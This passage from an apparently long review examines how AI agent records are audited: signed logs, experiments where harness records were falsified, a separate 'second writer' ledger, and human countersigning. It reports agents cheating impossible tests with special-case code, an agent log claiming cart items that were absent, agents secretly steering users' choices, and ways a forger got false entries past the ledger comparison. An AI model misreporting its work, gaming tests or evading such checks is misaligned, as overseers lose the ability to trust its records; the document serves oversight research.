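For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The auditor cannot report a violation, because a grant may have existed, but she can report the lost log as a separate failure. Otherwise, a firm could benefit from losing a log that showed a violation, because the finding would change from "contradicted" to "undecidable". A buyer could also make the loss of a log a breach of contract.

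In the last variation, the firm has chained and signed the agent's log, and the log passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm cannot tell who sent the fourth email without another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it.

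Zhao constructed all these records for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent. The example shows how the verdicts work, but not how often auditors would reach the right one.

### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

The fourth email illustrates the difference between integrity and completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if none are missing. Coverage is the related question of whether every relevant action appears in the records an auditor checks. Seals protect integrity, but Zhao argues, with a short proof, that they cannot establish completeness.

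Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged them. It may also have sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same either way, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict in both cases. An auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

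Signing the log does not help, because the agent signs the same two entries in either world. Leaving the last hash with an outside party does not help either, because that party would receive the same hash in both. The gateway's log does help, because it contains the third email in only one of the worlds. If the log of grants is complete and has no grant for that email, the auditor can answer "contradicted". Dai and colleagues, who examined the sixteen agent frameworks, have also tested sealed but false records in experiments.

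The proof is correct on its assumptions, but some of them are demanding, including that the auditor must never be wrong. Judges in patent cases did not hold themselves to that standard. They accepted Berry's notes on the width of his crystals partly because he had no reason to falsify them, and an auditor might similarly find it unlikely that a harness had dropped an email. Financial auditors also base opinions on samples, a practice Zhao leaves aside. A signed log can therefore be some evidence, though not proof, that nothing is missing.

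If the agent later listed its sent mail and the log saved the output, the third email would appear there and the two logs would differ. An accidental gap may leave such a trace, but someone who hides an email on purpose can remove the trace too. Both worlds must also be possible, and the firm could rule out the second by having the gateway refuse any attachment without a valid grant. Zhao recommends this check, although the firm would then depend on the gateway working and on the agent having no other way to send mail.

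Zhao also assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out but never record actions that did not happen. The proof still holds without this assumption, since a log that may also contain false entries is no better at showing completeness. The verdict on the press email is less secure without it, because the agent's account is shared. The gateway shows that the email was delivered, but only the agent's own entry links it to the agent. If the harness could write entries for emails the agent had not sent, the auditor would need the gateway to identify the sender in this case too.

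The other two logs must be accurate and outside the audited team's control. In the example, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the log of grants. That is probably good enough for a manager checking the team that runs the agent. It is not enough for an outside customer who distrusts the whole firm, because all three logs come from the firm. Zhao also treats an approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's own. An agent operating a browser in which the user is already signed in might be able to approve its own request.

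Zhao's main practical proposal is that each deployment should name a second writer for every class of consequential action. The second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record. Someone should then routinely check the two records for actions that appear in only one of them. For the 42 nM analysis, the laboratory could keep the table of readings on a server that its IT department runs and that logs every deletion. That log would show four removed wells, while the agent's record would show three, so a colleague could find the discrepancy in the morning without repeating the analysis.

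The second record needs enough detail to be useful. The working-group draft that Zhao cites sets seven minimum fields for an audit log, including the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that four emails had gone out, but not to whom. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is even less specific. It will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

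## Reading an agent's record compared with keeping a second one: the Hearsay experiments

Zhao argues for a second writer using a proof and an invented email log, while Dai and colleagues built one and measured what it caught. In the Hearsay study, they had AI agents repair software faults, kept a separate log of each run, and falsified some of the harness's records to see who would notice. The name comes from the courtroom rule that a party cannot prove a fact with its own out-of-court statement. For a similar reason, patent judges would not let Stephen Hahn prove his experiments with his own notebook.

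### Fourteen faults, five harnesses

The study used five harnesses. Programmers are normally present while aider, cline and opencode work, but SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent run unattended. Each of the fourteen tasks was to repair a fault. Eight tasks recreated failures from commercial software in small made-up projects. In one, a "dry run" option, which should only show what a program would do, wrote to the disk. The other six tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports.

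Dai and colleagues ran every harness on every task twice, using Claude Sonnet 5 and a limit of seven minutes per run, for a total of 140 primary runs. They then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro read the records of the primary runs. With each record, they received two files that the experimenters had written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. Each model had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, decide whether the agent had fixed it, and quote passages in support. In separate sessions, it had to decide whether someone had altered the record. Volunteers answered the same questions about samples of the records.

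A program then found each quoted passage and labelled it by its author. The agent's own words counted as "narration", while tool output and anything from outside the harness counted as "corroborated". In one mini-SWE-agent record, a tool output listed a test file as unchanged, and the agent repeated this in its next message and added that all checks passed. A quotation from the output was labelled corroborated, and a quotation from the message was labelled narration. The "corroborated" label is weaker than corroboration in a patent case, because the harness stored the tool output and could have changed it. The study therefore had a stricter label, "witnessed", for text that the harness had not written.

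Five volunteers checked the labels on 100 quotations and agreed with the program on 82. Of the other 18, they would have downgraded seven from corroborated to narration and upgraded one. They could not find the remaining ten, which the program had located word for word. The program's corroboration figures are therefore probably a little too high.

### Sixteen frameworks with no outside record

Dai and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including the five harnesses, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model had to cite a file and line for every score, and the final score was the majority result of three separate readings. None had such a record. Three had part of one, a lasting log meant for auditors, but an auditor would still have to trust the software that wrote it.

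Fourteen frameworks kept no lasting record of a session, or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. The other two only added to theirs.

Because a model did the scoring, the experimenters repeated the audit with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also found no complete outside record. Two people rechecked 33 scores for other properties and agreed with 26 (79%), just under the study's 80% minimum. They did not recheck the scores for this property, so the finding that no product keeps a complete outside record depends on the models having searched the code properly. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and a company could add its own outside logging to any of the sixteen audited.

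### Records that were false before anyone sealed them

To test a seal, Dai and colleagues modified aider to falsify its own record during 28 runs. In fourteen, it never recorded the agent's first reply. In the other fourteen, it added a closing statement, which the agent had not written, saying that the agent had re-run the whole test suite and every test had passed.

The harness's hash chain verified on all 28 records, because nobody had changed them afterwards. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to explain what had happened in the 14 records with the invented statement, it quoted the statement every time but correctly labelled it as the agent's own claim.

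Because SWE-agent doesn't save the tool calls it rejects, its records had gaps even when no one had tampered with them. With GPT-5.5, 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent (9%) were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 included a time limit in a form that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the other two were unexplained.

Across the three sets of runs, 33 of 365 untouched records would have misled a reader about what the model had written or done, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, only four of SWE-agent's 28 records had this problem. A laboratory that checks its harness with one model should therefore check it again after switching to another.

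### What readers could learn from one record

The records made the faults much easier to diagnose. The three models named the fault in 74 to 91% of the primary runs with the records, compared with 3 to 17% when they had only the finished code. Five volunteers read one run of each task, and their majority vote named the fault in 11 of the 14 runs.

| Reader | Named the fault | Own quotations it called corroborated | Quotations the program found corroborated | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies flagged |
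|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The exact level depends on the grading. Three models compared each answer with a key, and an answer counted as correct if two of them accepted it. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also graded its own answers. It was the strictest grader, accepting only 72% of Claude's answers, 59% of its own and 49% of Gemini's. Claude had driven some of the runs it read, but it did nearly as well on the runs by DeepSeek (83%) and GPT-5.5 (88%).

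Readers were much worse at reconstructing the work, and could understand what was wrong with the software without being able to list what the agent had done to it. They typically recovered only 33 to 40% of the agent's actions on the files that mattered, although they rarely invented any.

All three models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Gemini described 96% of its quotations as corroborated, but the program found that 41% were. The gap was 18 percentage points for Claude and 46 for DeepSeek. One of these models could easily countersign work based on the agent's own account while describing its evidence as tool output.

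Only 16 to 22% of the models' quotations were witnessed. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the readers' only outside material was the two files from the experimenters, and it would have been low for any reader who relied mainly on the record.

### Altered copies

A script made one change in each of 115 records from the primary runs to measure how well readers notice tampering. It deleted an entry from 46 records, rewrote an entry in 28 and added an invented entry to 41. Readers judged the altered and clean copies separately and could not compare them.

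Twenty volunteers gave three verdicts on every copy, and the majority decided. The panel noticed 42 of the 115 alterations, about 37%, and wrongly flagged 11 of the clean copies, about 10%. It caught nearly half of the inventions but only seven of the 28 rewrites. The volunteers were people the experimenters knew at their university, so professional auditors might do better.

Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and flagged 5% of the clean copies. Gemini detected 85% of the alterations but also flagged 42% of the clean copies, so its higher detection rate partly reflects a tendency to flag records whether or not anyone had changed them.

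The wording of the question affected the result. When the experimenters asked Claude directly whether each falsified aider record left out, changed or added anything, Claude now rejected all fourteen records with the invented test run and identified the false statement each time. A suspicious reader could notice that these records contained no output from the supposed run. Dai and colleagues had predicted that Claude would fail this test.

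But Claude also rejected five of the thirteen honest records, and it rejected only seven of the fourteen that lacked a reply. Those rates are too close for the verdict to be much use for detecting omissions. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to ask directly. Models that continued an edited conversation mentioned tampering in under 1% of cases, although some could detect it when asked. Continuing a conversation is different from auditing one, but in both settings the models rarely raised the problem themselves.

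### How the second writer works

The Hearsay study's second writer relies on the fact that any harness has to call the model and act on the computer. Both actions leave traces that other software can record.

1. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a separate program, a proxy, which logs every request and reply.
2. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, logs every program that starts, every file that changes and every exit code. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and it normally indicates success or failure.
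3. These entries go into a ledger outside the harness. Nobody can edit the ledger in normal use, its entries form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one. Another program copies the harness's record as it grows, so later edits to the record also show.
4. After the run, a program compares the record with the ledger, entry by entry. A message or tool output that only the ledger contains is an omission from the record. One that only the record contains is an invention or a rewrite.

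Each harness stores its record differently, so the comparison needs a short rule for splitting each format into entries. Some formats also need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error notice. The rest of the mechanism is about 230 lines of code. The proxy delayed a model call by about a millisecond. The ledgers took up 2.8 times as much space as the records they were used to check, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their entire record at every step and the copying program saved each version.

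In the 42 nM example, the model's command to remove the fourth well would have passed through the proxy on its way to the harness, so the comparison should show that the command is missing from the record.

### What the second writer caught and missed

The comparison flagged all 28 falsified aider records that the hash chain had accepted. It also flagged 98 of the 115 altered copies that the readers had judged. That test was partly too easy, because Dai and colleagues had written the rules using those records and could compare each altered copy with the original. Most of the 17 misses were SWE-agent records, which the test checked only for omissions.

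An auditor would have one record and rules written before it arrived. To get closer to that situation, the experimenters altered 115 records from the DeepSeek runs, which they had set aside while writing the original rules. The comparison reported 109 of the altered records. Its false alarm rate is unclear because the experimenters added some exemptions after reading these records. It flagged one of the 115 clean records with every exemption in place, and 37 with only the earlier exemptions.

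They therefore fixed all rules and exemptions before the first GPT-5.5 run. The comparison reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In 15 of those 84, it reported tool calls that SWE-agent had lost, but these were real gaps. To check that the rules were not too lax to flag anything, the experimenters compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, and all 199 were flagged.

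One of the two misses was a deleted entry. The other was a test result that the script had changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. This gap matters because readers would naturally check the last output to see whether the tests passed. The ledger contains the test program's exit code, but not what the program printed.

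Dai and colleagues later ran cline and opencode with GPT-5.5 under the same fixed rules. The comparison flagged none of 56 clean records and reported 52 of 56 alterations. Two results fell short of their predictions. The comparison found eight of cline's ten inventions, where they had expected at least 85%, and five of opencode's seven rewrites, where they had expected 90%. The total of 52 includes all eight of opencode's omissions, but the planned script found only three of them because it misread opencode's database. The same check found all eight after the experimenters decoded the file properly.

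The experimenters then gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip a false entry past the comparison. In 100 attempts, none of its 65 newly written entries passed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record did, because the comparison checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence somewhere. A dishonest harness could exploit this by repeating an early, truthful "all tests pass" after a later failure. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged two of 21 clean cline records.

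A harness can also give the model false results. In eleven runs, modified software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The model traffic then contained the same false result as the record, so comparing the two would not have exposed the change. Checking the exit codes exposed it in all eleven runs and produced no false alarms in fourteen honest runs.

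Giving readers the ledger helped much less than having a program do the comparison. The readers named the fault about as often as before, and the witnessed share of their quotations rose by only 5 to 12 points. In the experiment with the false test results, two runs ended with the fault still present. Claude reported this correctly from the record alone but reported both faults as fixed after it also read the ledger. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a second record can mislead a reader who does not check the right part of it.

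### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose a company has 1,000 agent records and someone has altered 100 of them. Before any check, a record picked at random has a 10% chance of being false. If a checker passes the record, that chance becomes the number of altered records the checker passes divided by the total number it passes.

With the rates rounded to whole percentages, the human panel would notice 37 of the 100 altered records and miss 63. It would wrongly flag 90 of the 900 clean ones and pass 810. A record that the panel passed would therefore have a 63 / (63 + 810) = 7.2% chance of being altered. The table shows the same calculation for the other checkers. The second writer's rates come from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs.

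| Checker | Altered records passed, of 100 | Clean records passed, of 900 | Chance that a passed record is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Human panel | 63 | 810 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51 | 720 | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | 855 | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 522 | 2.8% |
| Second writer | 3 | 900 | 0.3% |

A clean verdict from the panel barely changes what the company should believe. Gemini's clean verdict is stronger evidence than Claude's, but with Gemini the company would have to investigate 378 clean records to find 85 altered ones, compared with 45 clean records to find 49 altered ones with Claude.

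The 10% starting chance is invented, and no study in this section measured how often people falsify agent records. If the starting chance were 50%, the chance that a record was falsified despite a clean verdict would be 41% after the human panel, 35% after Claude and about 3% after the second writer, the same order as before.

The comparison also favours the second writer, because it and the readers judged different records. On the 115 alterations that the readers had judged, the second writer missed about 15%. If it raised no false alarms there, a record it judged clean would have a 1.6% chance of having been altered. Its two misses also came from a sample of only 66, so its true miss rate could plausibly be about 10%, which would make that chance 1.1%. Both figures are well below those for any of the readers.

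The most doubtful assumption is that real falsifications resemble the experimental ones. The second writer passed all 35 attempts by a forger who knew the original rules and only reused genuine sentences. If real forgers worked this way, a clean verdict from the second writer would leave the chance of falsification at 10%.

### Whether a better reader would be enough

Dai and colleagues conclude that a record becomes evidence because of who writes it. One objection is that they made the readers' job unusually hard. They improved the altering script five times, until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could pick out the altered one only 57.5% of the time, down from 83.7%. Early versions left clues such as duplicated identifiers and word counts that no longer added up. A careless forger might leave similar clues, and readers would then catch more alterations than they did in the study.

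However, a harness that writes a false entry during the run would automatically give it a fresh identifier and the right time. The careful alterations are therefore a reasonable model of a dishonest harness, but they are harder to detect than the edits of an employee in a hurry. The changed test verdicts were too easy to detect, because the script left the surrounding error messages in place, and a determined forger would have removed those too.

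Readers could improve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges treat an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it finished the task. In a test where agents wrote no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple statistical classifiers reliably detected false claims of success on the kind of task they were trained on, so some of the weakness lies in the particular readers. But a better reader can still use only what the record contains, and Zhao's proof about the missing email applies to any reader.

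Keeping a second record without a reader would be the opposite mistake. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any agent that passed must have cheated. A signed log outside the agent's reach recorded every tool call. Fixed rules applied to this log caught 27 of 55 cheats, while an AI judge caught all 55. The rules looked for signs such as edited test files, but the agents had cheated by writing a special exception into their code, which is easier to recognise by reading than to detect with a fixed rule.

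Every agent admitted the exception when asked for a final report, so the judge caught all 55 cheats from the reports alone. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that conceal what they did. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh hid two tool calls from a simple program that stood in for the judge by rewriting the agent's own transcript once, but the signed log still had both calls. He concludes that the record is what a judge should read, "not a replacement for one".

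The two studies are compatible because the Hearsay comparison tests whether a record matches what happened, while the *Truthgate* judge assesses whether what happened was honest work. The 42 nM analysis needs both checks. The ledger could show that the agent removed a fourth well, but someone who knows the laboratory's rule would still have to recognize that the rule did not allow it. If the harness had recorded all four exclusions, the two records would have agreed, and the comparison would not have revealed a problem with 42 nM.

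The second writer's results also come from favourable conditions. Every task was a short programming task, and in the GPT-5.5 runs the harness could reach the outside world only through the proxy. An agent that works for days, uses a browser and calls other companies' services would have many more routes to cover, and both records could miss an action taken through an uncovered one. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar comparison, in which hidden software logs each command and a program scores how well the agent's own list of steps matches the log. In that design too, the only record of the agent's intentions and inferences is its own account.

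Finally, the experimenters ran the sandbox and owned the ledger, so they could have rewritten it. In a real dispute, the company whose agent is in question would usually have that control. They tested one safeguard, which was to compare the ledger with the model provider's own copies of the traffic. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, they retrieved all 708 model calls within a day, and each copy was identical to the ledger's. For the later cline and opencode runs, the provider returned only 426 of 584 calls.

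Such copies would let a customer check what the harness sent to the model and what the model replied, without trusting the company. They do not include the exit codes or the list of changed files, which come from the company's machines. If the company also runs the model, the customer has no separate provider to ask.

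## What a human countersignature on agent work attests

Even if a second record confirms everything in the agent's 42 nM record, somebody has to decide whether the laboratory should use the number. Suppose a colleague signs the record, and her manager concludes from the signature that the analysis is sound. He has made four inferences, each depending on the one before: she read the record, she understood it, she would have noticed an error, and the work is sound because she noticed none.

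None of the four is safe. Some of the evidence comes from people checking AI agents, and some from hospitals and journals, where people have long checked other people's work.

### Signed, therefore read

AI companies run far more agents than their staff can follow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review. For Anthropic, it combines two of the company's own disclosures. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50, at most one in every million transcripts produced.

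The evidence does not support the broader statement in the report's executive summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. It covers only reviews by safety staff, and in Anthropic's case only those on the company's most-used internal platform. The OpenAI figure, 0.001 to 0.01%, is the share of coding runs that the company's monitoring escalated for review. Engineers also read agents' code in their ordinary work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's output, which implies that people still do a good deal of it. Nobody has published the share of agent work that people read for any reason.

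Nobody countersigns those transcripts either. A rule requiring it would take about 21,000 full-time readers, at one minute per transcript and 50 million transcripts a week. A company that imposed the rule without hiring them would get signatures on transcripts that nobody had read.

The same problem arises on a much smaller scale. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe setting groups of coding agents to work on several areas of optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks they had material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and the researchers estimated that reviewing it all would take months.

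Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that academic publishing assumes an author has checked the work and takes responsibility for it before anyone reviews it. They released the drafts with a clear warning that they had not checked everything. If they had submitted all 22 to journals under their own names, editors could not have told which ones the two had read.

A signer may also do less than the check her signature is supposed to represent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 (1%) independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose before the second had worked it out. The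 remaining checks were incomplete or did not happen.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between checking and fewer errors for doses that policy required nurses to check. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, perhaps because they were paying more attention. The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work. But a colleague who sees 42 nM in an agent's report and then looks through the record for support is like the nurse who has already heard the dose.

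### Read, therefore understood

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A reader can understand every sentence of an agent's account and still not know what the agent assumed.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running account of its steps beside screenshots of the pages it visits. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year.

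Ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong, even though the researchers marked generously. The aquarium charged different prices on different days and gave residents of Washington State a discount. The agent usually assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Three participants saw that prices varied by day, but they disagreed about whether to use an average, the highest price, or weekend prices only. A countersigner who wrote "understood" on such an answer would need to know which question the agent had answered, as well as how it calculated the total.

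Specialists face a version of this too. Some of the proofs from Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents have passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, so the formal statements follow from their assumptions. The two researchers have not yet confirmed that these statements match the claims in the drafts, which takes someone who understands both. They also suspect that, for some results, they may lack the ability as well as the time to judge whether to trust them.

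### Understood, therefore an error would have been noticed

In another task from the first study, participants asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Nothing here was difficult to understand, but the participant compared the log with the order instead of with the cart, which was available in the same window.

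The aquarium task produced a subtler error. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. Others saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One remarked that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust the agent anyway.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built three shorter ways of presenting a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the supporting screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, whether the answers were correct. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so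 some of that difference may be due to the tasks. When participants accepted wrong answers, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done it the same way. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly, and a flowchart mostly shows the plan.

The third study tested an improved checklist, linked to the full account of the run, against a display much like the original. Twelve new participants judged four answers, two right and two wrong, with each display. They could look things up in a browser and had about five minutes per answer.

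| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are derived from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. By these counts, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. The new display did not help people catch more errors. It made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, possibly because they saw a column of green ticks. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

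With only 12 participants, the estimates are rough. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Still, participants missed 11 of 24 errors with either display, even though they knew that some answers might be wrong and their only job was to find out which. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday use, and one admitted they could "shut [their] brain off" with such systems. The volunteers who looked for tampering in the Hearsay records did worse, noticing about 37% of the alterations.

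Experts reviewing human work miss many errors too. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the last, and training made little difference. They may have detected somewhat more than they reported, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list the rest. But an editor who received a favourable review of one of these papers would have been wrong to conclude that an expert had looked for the major errors and found none.

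### Nothing noticed, therefore the work is sound

Long records add a further difficulty, because a countersigner may read only part of one. Suppose an agent's run has 400 steps, two of which are bad, and a colleague reads 40 steps chosen at random. The chance that the first step she picks is a good one doesn't tell her much, so it is easier to work out the chance that both bad steps fall among the 360 she leaves unread:

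360/400 × 359/399 = 0.81

She therefore has a 19% chance of reading at least one bad step. She would need to read 118 steps for an even chance and 311 for a 95% chance, and reading 311 would save her little work compared with reading them all.

Those figures assume that she recognises every bad step she reads. If she recognises only half of them, which is close to the rate at which participants caught wrong answers in the third Magentic-UI study, her chance of finding a problem falls from 19% to about 10%. If one run in ten contains two such steps, and she reads her 40 steps and finds nothing, the chance that this run is one of the bad ones falls from 10% to 9%. Her manager therefore learns almost nothing from her signature, even though she did what she said she did.

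She could do much better by choosing which steps to read. If only 30 of the 400 steps changed the data, and those are the steps where an error would matter, she can read all 30 in less time than the random 40. But this depends on knowing where errors are likely to be, and she could miss a bad choice of analysis, which may not change any data.

A witness would not find the fourth excluded well in the 42 nM record, or the external email missing from the firm's log in Zhao's example, whichever steps they chose to check.

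Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the drafts they checked, and the agents had already caught and corrected some serious errors. But the researchers write that "finding no error does not show that none remains", and that their partial check does not establish how much of the unread material is sound. They have not measured how often their checking misses errors.

Apollo Research has planted problems in real agent runs to see what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

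### Noticing when a result makes no physical sense

People do catch errors that agents miss, particularly when they look at results instead of reading accounts of them. The best-documented case is a set of X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). One scientist directed a team of agents through three sessions totalling more than 50 hours of active work. A lead agent took instructions and passed tasks to other agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the X-ray patterns and chose where on the sample to measure next.

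In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then saw on a live map that the points still lay on a grid 0.05 mm apart. An agent found that the setting was correct but the program that chose the points was not using it, and fixed the fault. A colleague who read only the record would have seen the confirmation and had little reason to doubt it.

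The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards regions with the wrong kind of crystal packing, and that the analysis reported an orientation for patterns with no real peak. Both were judgements about what the sample could plausibly be doing. Agents were good at finding the cause of a problem in code and logs, often after the scientist had pointed out the problem.

An Anthropic model used the sessions' complete transcripts to reconstruct who had made, caught and fixed each error. Human annotators and two OpenAI models checked parts of the results. The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in the first two sessions and 26% in the third. The scientist's catches of other participants' errors made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three sessions, while the lead agent's made up 18%, 25% and 22%. These percentages cover only errors that somebody caught,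 so they don't show how many everyone missed. They also come from one scientist at one instrument.

The scientist also made mistakes, including using a wrong data folder, giving a measurement value that was off by a factor of ten, and stating that no data had been collected when the files were already on the disk. The agents caught some of these mistakes. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant in making, finding or fixing the error. It would be hard to describe such an experiment as work that the agents did and a human verified.

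A morning review would lack much of what made the scientist useful. The scientist watched the maps as they developed, could question any agent directly, and could change the experiment the same day. In terms of the five statements, the scientist saw a good part of the work happen. A colleague who finds 42 nM suspiciously low could contribute something similar, but "read and understood" does not show whether she opened the raw readings.

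### Responsibility and the means to check

A signature might be worth having even if the signer catches few errors, because it makes a particular person responsible for the work and obliges her to answer questions about it. Knowing this may make her more careful before she signs, and she can also refuse to sign. The kernel's developers rely on this kind of responsibility when they require a human to answer for AI-written code. The FDA also relied on it when it told Purolea that an authorised person must clear whatever its agents produced.

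But responsibility helps only if the responsible person can do something about the risk. If the laboratory blames the colleague for the missing fourth well, it blames someone who could not have found it in what she was given. Whoever chose the harness, or decided against keeping a second record, was much better placed to prevent the error. A signature can then make matters worse, because the people who could have fixed the system can blame her instead. The same applies to a manager who must sign 200 agent reports a day. Everyone involved knows that he will sign most of them without reading them, because at two minutes each they would take nearly seven hours.

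Liability could lead signers to demand the means to check, so someone responsible for the 42 nM result might insist on seeing the raw readings. This is plausible for a senior quality officer who can hold up a batch of medicine, but less so for a junior analyst with a deadline. The nurses in the hospital study were responsible for children's medicines and worked under a policy that required checks, but responsibility alone did not give them the time or the habit, and they hardly ever checked independently.

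An agent can also make the real decision even when a person has formal authority over it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. That figure needs a comparison with what people would have chosen without the agent, but it is high enough to justify caution about treating an approval as an independent judgement.

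Even a prompt and attentive reviewer may not be able to act in time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. If the reviewer had signed the transcript when the review began, the signature would have correctly shown that a human had looked at it promptly, even though the agent kept working.

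A fair test of whether a signature assigns responsibility or only blame is what the signer could have done differently. She needs access to the sources behind the record, enough time to use them, and permission to refuse to sign without being punished for the delay. If she has all three and signs without looking at the sources, it is reasonable to hold her accountable.

### What would make the signature worth more

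The easiest improvement is for the signer to state what she reviewed and what she left out. If she writes "I read 40 of the 400 steps, chosen at random", a manager can do the calculation above and see how little her review rules out. "I read every step that changed the data table" is more useful, and he can ask how she identified those steps. If she reviewed a summary that another AI system had written, as happens to flagged transcripts at Anthropic, she should say so, because she is vouching for much less.

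The countersigner should also name the steps she compared with a source outside the record. The shopping-cart error would have been obvious to anyone who looked in the cart, and the 42 nM error is nearly as easy to find. The plate had 96 wells and the agent reported three exclusions, so the table it used for the curve should have 93 rows, but it has 92. A colleague could find this in a minute by counting the rows, without repeating the analysis or knowing much about the compound. She could then write, "I have not signed because the fitted table has 92 rows, and three exclusions would leave 93."

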